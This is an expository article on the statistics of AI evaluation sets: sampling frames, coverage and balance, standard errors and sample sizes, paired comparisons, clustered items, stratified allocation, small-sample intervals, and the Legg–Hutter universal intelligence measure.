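# Sampling, size and balance of evaluation sets for general AI capabilities

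## What an evaluation set is a sample of

An evaluation set is a finite collection of questions or tasks that people give to an AI system to judge what it can do or how safely it behaves. Developers use them to compare models, and companies and governments use them to decide whether a system is fit for a job. When many groups share one set and score it by the same rules, they usually call it a benchmark.

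The items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a far larger set of possible items, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. Few people who run a benchmark care about its particular questions. They want to use the results to estimate how the system will do on questions it wasn't asked.

It is easy to say what that larger set contains for some evaluation sets and very hard for others. An insurance company might write 200 items to test an assistant that reads claims and decides whether to pay, refuse or pass the file to a person. A research group might also write 200 items, but to measure "general reasoning". Both tests could return a score of 75%. The insurer can list every claim it received last year, but nobody can make such a list of the problems that call for reasoning.

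### Items, populations and frames

An item is one question or task that the evaluator scores on its own. In the claims test, an item is a claim file with the correct decision; in the reasoning test, it might be a logic puzzle with a single answer. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that people sometimes call a single test item a "sample". The 200 "samples" in a software log are therefore one sample of 200 items in the statistician's sense. The Network calls one attempt at an item a "trial", and evaluators often run several trials per item.

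The target population is all the tasks the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. Statistics Canada, in *Selection of a sample*, tells survey-takers to define it by the kind of unit, the place and the period. The insurer can fairly easily define its population as the motor, home, travel and liability claims that customers in one country will file next year.

To sample the population, the evaluator needs a sampling frame, which is the list or source the items come from. The insurer's frame is last year's claims database. It will not match the target population exactly, because next year's claims may include a kind of damage that last year's did not, and claims that staff settled by telephone may not be on file. By Statistics Canada's standard, a good frame is complete and current, with no duplicates and nothing from outside the population. A claims database can fall short of that, for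 example by listing a reopened claim twice, but the insurer can look for such faults, count them and often repair them.

The research group has no such list to check. Among benchmarks whose authors defined what they were measuring, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Without an agreed definition, it is unclear which tasks belong to the population. In practice, the sampling frame is whatever sources the group takes its items from, such as university examinations and an older benchmark, regardless of the test's title.

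GPQA Diamond, a well-known benchmark, is almost exactly this size. It has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *GPQA Diamond*, Liquid AI's page on how it runs the test. Vals AI's results page, also titled *GPQA Diamond*, describes the questions as requiring deep reasoning. They no doubt do, but none of them comes from law, scheduling or household budgeting, so the score alone doesn't show how well a model reasons in general.

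People use a narrow benchmark to draw conclusions about a single defined task or product, and a general benchmark to draw conclusions about ability across many kinds of task. The two differ in the population they sample, not in length or difficulty, so a narrow test can be long and very hard. Some benchmarks fall in between, and Bean and colleagues sort benchmarks into general capabilities, general applications and specific applications. For a test of writing database queries, for instance, someone could at least roughly describe the population from the queries that firms run, although no one has the full list.

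### How items get into a set

In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Suppose last year's database holds 40,000 claims. The insurer numbers them and has a computer draw 200 numbers at random, which gives every claim a 1 in 200 chance. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* explains that the chances need not be equal. Because they are known, the evaluator can correct for any differences when calculating the score.

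Evaluators often divide the population into groups, such as types of claim, called strata (singular stratum), and draw from each one separately. One reason is that small groups get too few items in a simple random sample. If liability claims make up 5% of the insurer's database, a simple random draw of 200 will yield about ten of them. In Statistics Canada's illustration, a simple random sample of 25,000 high school students from across Canada contains only a little over 100 from Prince Edward Island, probably too few for a detailed analysis of that province.

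A convenience sample consists of whatever items were easy to obtain. These items may share a feature that the evaluator never considered. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its setters write problems with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's success on them does not predict how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers.

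In purposive selection, someone who knows the field uses judgement to pick items that fit a plan. Bean and colleagues call this targeted sampling. In *Conducting Surveys*, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada accepts this kind of selection as a systematic method, provided that the person choosing knows the population well enough. It rejects haphazard selection, such as taking volunteers or whoever seems typical. The Office notes that the likely size of the error is harder to estimate with a judgement-based sample than with a probability sample.

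The insurer can use all of these methods. The research group cannot draw a probability sample of reasoning problems, because it has no sampling frame for them. It could pick textbooks at random from a list and then pick exercises at random from each, but that would be a probability sample of textbook exercises only.

### Coverage, balance and representativeness

Coverage is the share of the population's categories that have at least one item in the set. Balance is how the items, or their weights in the score, are divided among those categories. The table below uses invented figures to show three ways to divide 200 items in the claims test among four types of claim. Each version includes all four types, so each has full coverage.

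| Claim type | Share of last year's claims | Assistant's pass rate | Items: mostly motor | Items: equal | Items: proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 60% | 90% | 185 | 50 | 120 |
| Home | 25% | 80% | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Travel | 10% | 60% | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Liability | 5% | 40% | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| **All claims (expected score)** | 100% | 82% | 87.8% | 67.5% | 82% |

The same assistant's expected score ranges from 67.5% to 87.8% depending on the balance of the set, and only the proportional version gives its true rate on the insurer's claims. The equal version measures accuracy on liability claims much more precisely, because it has fifty of them instead of ten. The insurer can still recover the overall 82% from it by multiplying the result for each type by that type's share of claims and adding the products. An evaluator can therefore correct for an unbalanced set by weighting the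 results, as long as every group has enough items and the evaluator knows each group's share.

The research group might divide its reasoning test into deduction, planning, arithmetic and causal explanation, with 50 items of each. Nobody knows what fraction of all reasoning each type makes up, and no register records it. Equal weights are therefore the group's choice, even if they look neutral, and different weights would give a different score.

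An evaluation set is representative to the extent that results on it hold for the target population. Statisticians have disagreed about how to achieve this since the 1890s. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the founder of Norway's statistical office, argued for samples that would reflect a population in miniature (Brewer, *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, 2014). Matching a benchmark to a list of subjects and difficulty levels is a similar approach.

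The best-known failure of this approach came from Italy. The statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose a sample of the 1921 census to keep, because the authorities were going to destroy the original sheets. They took 29 of the country's 214 districts, chosen so that the averages of seven characteristics would match those of Italy as a whole. Those seven averages did match. But Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, pointed out that the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly with the national figures. The way values were spread around the average agreed even less well, and this was true of the seven matched characteristics too. (Histories such as *Sample survey theory and methods* call the older practice "balanced" sampling, which is a different use of the word from the one above.)

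Neyman applied the term "representative" to the method of sampling. He called a method representative if, whatever the population looks like, the statistician can state limits for the error and say how often such statements will be wrong. Random sampling within strata meets this standard, but matching by judgement does not, because nobody can tell whether the sample is good without a much larger enquiry.

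The Italian case is weaker evidence against judgement than it first appears, because twenty-nine very large districts would make a poor sample however one picked them. Brewer treats the small number as the argument nobody could dispute, and thinks that statistical models are useful alongside random selection. People who write a reasoning test have to rely on judgement in any case, and so lose any guarantee about the size of the error.

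### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Suppose the claims assistant passes 150 of its 200 items, a score of 75%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that this score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is the system's expected accuracy on exactly the items in the set, while generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar items.

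*Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark score as depending on chance in two ways. A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so it has some probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of getting each item *i* right. These probabilities also vary between items, with a mean of *μ* across the whole population of items. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>200</sub>, and generalized accuracy is *μ*. The margin is wider for generalized accuracy because it has to allow for the random selection of the 200 items as well as the model's inconsistency on each one, while the margin for benchmark accuracy allows only for the inconsistency.

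Suppose an assistant always gives the same answer to the same claim and passes 150 of the 200 claims in a benchmark. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 75%, with no margin of error, because a second run would produce the same 150 passes. A fresh draw of 200 claims would probably produce a different number. If the original 200 were a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for the assistant's accuracy on all claims would be about six percentage points either way.

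Running each item several times reduces the effect of a model's inconsistent answers, but not the effect of chance in which questions were selected. Liquid AI puts every GPQA Diamond question to a model five times and so collects 990 answers, which gives a good measure of performance on those 198 questions but doesn't enlarge the sample of questions. The distinction between performance on these questions and performance on others like them can decide whether one model counts as better than another. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the Keller study, mentions pairs of models that differ significantly on GPQA Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On Vals AI's list of September 2026, the three best models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The first and third are about one and a half questions apart, and a new set of questions from the same source could easily reorder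 all three.

Which quantity matters depends on the use. If the insurer has a file of 200 claims that earlier versions of the assistant got wrong, and wants to know whether the new version handles them, it needs benchmark accuracy. If it wants to know how the assistant will do on next year's claims, it needs generalized accuracy, which is roughly what most people who quote a benchmark score have in mind.

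Even the wider margin applies only to problems like those in the benchmark, because that is how Keller and colleagues define the population. On the reasoning test, generalized accuracy means accuracy on more problems of the sort that the research group happened to collect. If the group's sources contained no planning problems, the margin does not reflect that omission, and adding more items from the same sources will narrow the margin without adding any planning problems.

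### The decisions behind every set

Anyone who builds an evaluation set decides what to draw from, how many items to take and how much weight to give each group of items. Survey designers make much the same choices. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* describes grouping the units on the frame, determining the sample size and allocating the sample among the groups. A builder who doesn't choose weights still sets them implicitly, because a plain average weights each group by its share of the items.

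The evidence on these decisions comes from several fields. Researchers have studied what to sample from by comparing test items with records of what people do at work and what they ask of AI products, and linguists have long experience of collecting texts to represent a whole language. Sampling theory relates the number of items to the margin of error, and experiments with reduced sets show how few items can reproduce the result of a full one. Re-analyses of published benchmarks can show how much scores and rankings change when groups are weighted differently. Researchers have also rebuilt well-known test sets by following the original procedure and then run the same systems on the old and new versions, which is about as direct a check on representativeness as anyone has found. Safety evaluations need separate treatment because a dangerous failure may occur once in many thousands of uses,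 and a set of 200 typical items, however well balanced, will probably not contain it.

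## How sampling theory sets the number of items

If an assistant passes 150 of 200 randomly drawn claims, its score of 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way. An evaluator who knows what margin is acceptable can work backwards from it to calculate how many items to collect.

### The standard error of a score

Score each item 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let *p* be the system's pass rate over the whole population. A randomly drawn item scores 1 with probability *p*, which puts it 1 − *p* above the average. It scores 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which puts it *p* below. The variance of an item's score is the average squared distance:

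*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent draws add up, so the total over *n* items has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get an average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the score from one sample and the score over the whole population:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

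With a reasonably large sample, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so evaluators usually quote 1.96 standard errors as the margin of error. They don't know the true rate, *p*, so they use the observed score to calculate the standard error instead. For a system with 80% accuracy, the margins are as follows.

| Items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
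| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 198 | 5.6 points |
| 246 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 6,147 | 1.0 point |
| 12,000 | 0.7 points |

The 198-item row matches the size of GPQA Diamond, and 12,000 is roughly the size of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark in 14 subjects. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) rearrange the formula to *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/margin² and use it to get 246 items for a five-point margin. The evaluator has to guess *p* in advance. The cautious guess is 50%, where the variance is largest and a five-point margin needs 385 items.

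The size of the population hardly affects how many items are needed, unless the sample is a large part of the sampling frame. Drawing 200 claims from a database of 40,000 multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 200/40,000), which reduces it by about a quarter of one per cent. An insurer with four million claims would therefore need practically the same sample.

### Comparing two systems

Most people run a benchmark to find out which of two systems is better, which requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. If each system answers its own random set of items, the variance of the difference is the sum of the variances of the two scores. For two systems that score about 80% on separate sets of 198 items, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly eight points.

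It is usually better to give both systems the same items and take the difference on each one. A badly scanned claim file will probably trip up both versions of an assistant, in which case it lowers both scores and leaves the gap alone. If *A* and *B* are the two systems' scores on an item,

variance of (*A* − *B*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

and the covariance is positive when the two systems tend to find the same items hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the saving "free", since it costs nothing beyond keeping the results for each item.

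To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, *δ*, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. Common choices are 80% power and a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The observed gap then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting *δ* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

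*n* = 2.80² × *V*/*δ*²

where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single item.

Suppose the insurer's old assistant passes 80% of claims and a new version passes 83%. If their successes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 30% of claims, and the insurer would need about 2,600 claims to detect the three-point gap. If their results differ on only 10% of claims, about 860 are enough.

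Miller also works through a three-point gap under different assumptions. Each system's score on an item is its probability of answering correctly, which an evaluator can read directly from some models on some multiple-choice tests. Miller assumes that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, and that the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller puts *V* at 1/9, arrives at 969 items, and suggests that new evaluation sets should have at least 1,000. The value of *V* is an arithmetic slip, because the stated assumptions give *V* = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and therefore about 727 items.

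Using probabilities as scores makes a much bigger difference than the slip does. If each system answers every item once and either passes or fails, chance in the answers adds 1/6 to *V* for each system, which brings *V* to 5/12. The same three-point gap then requires about 3,600 items. A thousand items is a sensible minimum only if the evaluator can remove most of that chance variation or the two systems agree closely.

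Many published comparisons fall short of these numbers. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, Card and colleagues found in 2020 that test sets of standard size in language research had too little power to detect many of the differences that papers reported as significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the 2.80 rule to ten leading models on a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to detect reliably with the benchmark's 12,032 items.

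How closely two models' results agree can determine whether the gap between them is large enough to pass the rule. In Kotawala's data, a gap of 0.91 points between the seventh and eighth models, whose results had a correlation of 0.90, was large enough. A gap of 0.86 points between the eighth and ninth, whose results had a correlation of 0.75, was not. On an older leaderboard of smaller models, pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons. A gap that fails the rule may still be real, but a set of that size can't reliably detect it.

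### Why repeated runs cannot replace items

Repeated runs average out a system's inconsistent answers but not the luck in which items were chosen. Miller shows how much they can help by splitting the variance of an item's score into a part between items and a part within them. With *K* runs of each of *n* items, the variance of the overall score is

(variance between items + variance within items/*K*)/*n*

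Adding items shrinks the whole variance, but adding runs per item shrinks only the second term inside the brackets. If pass rates on the items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs then cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and even unlimited runs cannot cut it by more than two thirds. In this example, 200 items with unlimited runs give the same variance as 600 items run once.

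The limit also applies to comparisons. On a 198-item set, under Miller's assumptions with *V* corrected, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about 12.9 points for one run per item and 6.8 points for ten. Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 5.7 points.

Repeated runs can still be very worthwhile. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analysed results for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that inconsistency between runs usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of items does. This makes sense because pairing removes much of the variation in item difficulty that affects both models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one run. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well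 reduces it to between 2 and 4.

How much reruns help depends on the task and the settings. NIST compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One involves solving word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. Across reruns, the models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. Reruns would therefore help more on the logic task, while extra items would help more on the table task.

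Lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers, is a poor substitute for either. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. Its answer to each item no longer varies between runs, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Users may also run the model at a different temperature from the one tested.

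### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula holds for items drawn independently. Many sets contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or many versions of one arithmetic problem. A system that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong, so the tenth question adds less information than the first.

Suppose each group has *m* items, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group. Each item has variance *s*². The variance of a group's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*²:

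*ms*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*rs*² = *ms*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Without the correlation, the total would have variance *ms*². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which grouping raises the variance above that of a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces this number when the groups are large. For 500 items in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 items are as informative as about 147 independent ones.

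Miller measured the effect on evaluations of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a formula that accounts for the grouping by passage gave 1.34, about three times as much. The design effect is therefore about nine, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by 10%.

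In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well the theory predicts the spread of real scores. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school arithmetic problems built from templates, each of which yields many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of these problems and recorded how much one model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten versions each of ten templates. The ordinary formula gave 95% intervals of about the same width in both cases, but in the second case only 51% of them contained the right value.

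The correlation within a template was about 0.74. At that correlation, the simple design effect predicts that the spread will grow by a factor of 2.8, but on problems not used in the estimate it grew by a factor of 3.5. The two figures differed because a draw from 100 templates used up much of the available pool, and so varied less than the simple formula assumes. When Qiu allowed for the limited pool, the prediction was almost exact.

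In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project are much less alike, with a typical correlation of about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set would. The problem is also hard to detect in a set with so few sources, because tasks from one project don't show how scores differ between projects. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results on a wider range of sources. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of ten other systems were enough to plan an evaluation of a typical new system.

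Whether a category counts as a group in this sense depends on the population. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the benchmark could not separate rose from four to six. One of the additional pairs had a gap of 6.6 points. Kotawala calculated that 432 items would be enough to detect this gap if the items were treated as independent, but that 13,621 would be needed with subjects as groups, because one model's lead varied so much from subject to subject.

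That larger number is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range that the test could have included. If the evaluator cares only about these 14, and any new version of the test would contain all of them in the same proportions, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty. Qiu showed the difference on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The ordinary intervals were far too narrow when each draw of problems included only some of the combinations of topic and difficulty, but wide enough when every draw kept the same mix.

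### Dividing the items among strata

An evaluator who fixes the mix of groups in advance must decide how many items to give each group, or stratum. For example, 90% of the questions a help-desk assistant gets might be about billing, and it might answer 80% of those correctly. If the other 10% are about technical faults and it answers 60% of those correctly, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%.

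If each stratum *h* has a share *W<sub>h</sub>* of the population, a pass rate *p<sub>h</sub>* and *n<sub>h</sub>* items, the variance of the weighted overall score is the sum over the strata of

*W<sub>h</sub>*² × *p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)/*n<sub>h</sub>*

The formula squares each stratum's share, so measuring a small stratum poorly adds little error to the overall score. The table applies the formula to 200 items and gives standard errors in percentage points.

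| Allocation (billing/faults) | Overall | Billing | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (180/20) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Neyman (176/24) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Compromise (140/60) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Equal (100/100) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Proportional allocation estimates the overall score well, but its estimate for technical faults is almost useless, with a 95% margin of more than plus or minus 20 points. Equal allocation more than halves the standard error for faults but makes the overall score less precise, because half the items go to a category that makes up only a tenth of use. With equal allocation, the evaluator also has to weight the two results by their shares of use to get the overall score, as with the insurer's claims.

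Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error for the overall score. Adding one item to a stratum reduces the overall variance by roughly *W<sub>h</sub>*²*p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)/*n<sub>h</sub>*². At the best allocation this reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving an item from one stratum to another would lower the variance further. The number of items in each stratum must therefore be proportional to *W<sub>h</sub>* × √(*p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)), so larger strata and those with less predictable results get more items.

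The gain here is too small to show in the table, because pass/fail results at 80% and 60% accuracy are almost equally variable. It would be larger if the assistant answered 99% of billing questions and 50% of technical ones correctly. The best split would then be 128/72, which would reduce the overall standard error from 1.3 points under the proportional split to 1.0. But the evaluator would need to know the approximate pass rates in advance, and the best split for one system may not be the best for another.

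The best balance therefore depends on how the results will be used. A company deciding whether to keep the assistant may want one average, and proportional allocation is close to ideal for that. A team deciding what to fix wants a profile, meaning a separate score for each stratum, and needs enough items in every stratum it reports. If both matter, the 140/60 compromise is attractive because it loses only 0.2 points of overall precision and cuts the standard error for faults from 11.0 to 6.3.

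A detailed profile also makes false alarms more likely because it involves more comparisons. Among 40 comparisons between equal systems, about two will look significant at the 5% level. Kotawala calculates that keeping the risk of any false alarm to 5% across 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items needed for each.

### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. The approximation can be bad when there are few items, and evaluators often have few because good ones are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. It also mentions FrontierMath, which has around 300 research-level mathematics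 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

The normal interval fails most obviously when a system passes every item. If a system gets all 30 items right, the observed *p* is 1, so *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 items can't establish that the system is perfect. A system with a true accuracy of 95% has about a 21% chance of passing all 30, and whenever it does, the interval misses the true value.

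Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often different types of interval contain a system's true accuracy. They drew 100 values for the true accuracy, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and for each value generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

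At 100 items the shortfall averages two and a half percentage points, which is tolerable for many purposes. The trouble is that an evaluator with one set of results cannot tell how far off the interval is, and better ones take no more effort. One of the two that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single pass rate is the Wilson interval. The normal interval uses the standard error at the observed score. The Wilson interval consists of every possible true rate *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that *p*. When all *n* items are passes, its lower end is the value of *p* that satisfies

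1 − *p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and simplifying gives *p* = *n*/(*n* + 1.96²). For 30 items this is 30/33.84, or about 89%, so the interval runs from 89% to 100%.

They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 30 out of 30, it is about 89% to 99.9%. The choice of method matters less as the set grows. For the insurer's 150 passes out of 200, the normal interval is 69.0% to 81.0% and the Wilson interval is 68.6% to 80.5%.

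Bowyer and colleagues recommend another Bayesian method for paired comparisons on small sets. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, later tested many methods on sets of 15 to 100 items, using both artificial data and subsamples of real benchmark results. For the gap between two systems on the same pass/fail items, an adjustment to the normal interval by the statisticians Bonett and Price had better worst-case performance than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. Bootstrap intervals for these paired results were still too narrow at 100 items. The Wilson interval was again the best for a single pass rate. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

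Reliable intervals are even harder to get from small sets with grouped items. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave reliable intervals at every size. Safety tests raise the related question of what we can conclude when a system shows no failures.

### What the margin means when nobody drew the items

All of these formulas assume random selection, but most benchmark developers instead took questions from examinations, commissioned them from experts or collected them from software projects. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012), a chapter by the statisticians Richard Berk and David Freedman, describes statistical inference from convenience samples as "a risky business". Berk and Freedman think it is better to repeat a study than to calculate what would happen in principle if someone repeated it.

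Miller replies by assuming that the items are a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. A critic can object that this is circular, because all we know about this population is that the items would be a random sample of it. The objection is right insofar as the assumption cannot make a set of exam questions a sample of all reasoning.

The margin of error still has a more modest meaning, which is how much the score would typically change if the same process produced another set of the same size. This is quite concrete for GSM-Symbolic, whose templates can generate new problems on demand, and fairly concrete for a team of question writers who could keep working to the same instructions. It is much vaguer for a one-off collection from sources that no longer produce anything similar. Even then, the calculation is useful as a warning. If a gap between two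 models could easily come from luck in the choice of items, it is weak evidence that one of them is better at anything beyond those items.

Evaluators who only want accuracy on the benchmark itself don't need to assume that its items come from a larger hypothetical population. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives the example of auditing a particular question bank. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which concerns models that select relevant studies for a literature review, makes the point with a complete set of abstracts. If the researchers already have the correct decision for every abstract in the review, they have the whole population and no sampling error. If they check a random subset to decide whether to trust the model with the rest, they need an interval, and the population is the actual set of abstracts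 in the review.

The margin of error leaves out every error that would recur in a second set made by the same process, and adding items does not reduce these errors. Examples include wrong answer keys, a model that saw the items or close copies of them during training, and a source that lacks a whole category of tasks.

Suppose the insurer's database omits liability claims, which make up 5% of all claims and which the assistant passes only 40% of the time. The assistant's true pass rate is 82% on all claims but 84.2% on the claims in the database. If a random sample of 200 items from the database gives a score of 84.2%, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 89% and includes the true rate of 82%. With 20,000 items and the same score, the interval runs from 83.7% to 84.7% and excludes it.

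## Which tasks should count towards general ability

People who test general ability can't check whether an evaluation set is representative until they decide which tasks belong to the population and how much each one counts. They could base the weights on wages, working time or usage, which requires records of what people do. The main theoretical proposals instead start from the mathematics of computation or the psychology of human intelligence.

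### Every task a computer can describe

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that repeatedly receives an action from the agent and sends back an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and earns a dollar for each correct guess.

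Their population contains every environment that a computer program can describe, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results:

*Υ*(*π*) = sum over all environments *μ* of 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *μ*. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of description, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe than another therefore counts for 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1,024, as much.

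They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They think a test of intelligence should on average reward agents for following this principle, and so should give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the razor. The argument for the weights has a gap, because someone can prefer simple explanations without thinking that simple tasks matter more than complicated ones.

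The weights fit the common intuition that excelling at a single task is not general ability. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a tiny weight. An agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it gets some reward in many simple environments. However, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment.

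### A test made of random programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a working test by drawing programs at random. If a computer generates random bits until they form a complete program, the chance of getting any particular program of *L* bits is 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. Short programs therefore turn up more often, in roughly the proportions the formula requires. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled programs.

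They wrote the environments in a programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth they added for random events. They discarded programs that ran for too long, ignored the agent's actions or produced no output. Each long program is unlikely to be drawn, but there are so many of them that simple tasks did not dominate the test. Just under 40% of the programs in a trial draw had ten symbols or fewer.

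Legg and Veness also divided the programs into strata by length and by the patterns of symbols they contained. They sampled more heavily from strata that had a large share of the population or variable results, which is the rule behind Neyman allocation. This made the test about four times as efficient. In games of 100,000 rounds, six agents ranked in the expected order, from one that acted at random up to MC-AIXI, an approximation of the theoretically best agent. In shorter games MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly, so the ranking also depends on the length of the game.

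This is a rare general test with a sampling frame and known chances of selection, but its population is odd. Legg and Veness inspected some of the environments and could not understand many of those with around 30 symbols. A random sample supports conclusions about games of this kind, but it is not obvious why these games should matter to anyone who wants a system to read contracts or plan a journey.

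### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or formally, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Veness point out that a language built around lists would give short descriptions, and so large weights, to environments involving lists. A language built around logical rules would favour logical problems.

Legg and Hutter reply that the choice of language makes little difference to description lengths. A program that translates between two languages has some fixed length *c*, so switching languages changes the length of any shortest description by at most *c* bits, and *c* is small for reasonable languages. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest description, so even a *c* of 10 bits can change the weight by a factor of up to about a thousand.

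Hutter himself later helped show how serious this problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can bring any computable strategy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It can also bring the score of the agent that is best under the original weights close to the minimum. One of their constructions gives a large weight to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour, so the best strategy is to stick to that pattern, however foolish it would be elsewhere. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

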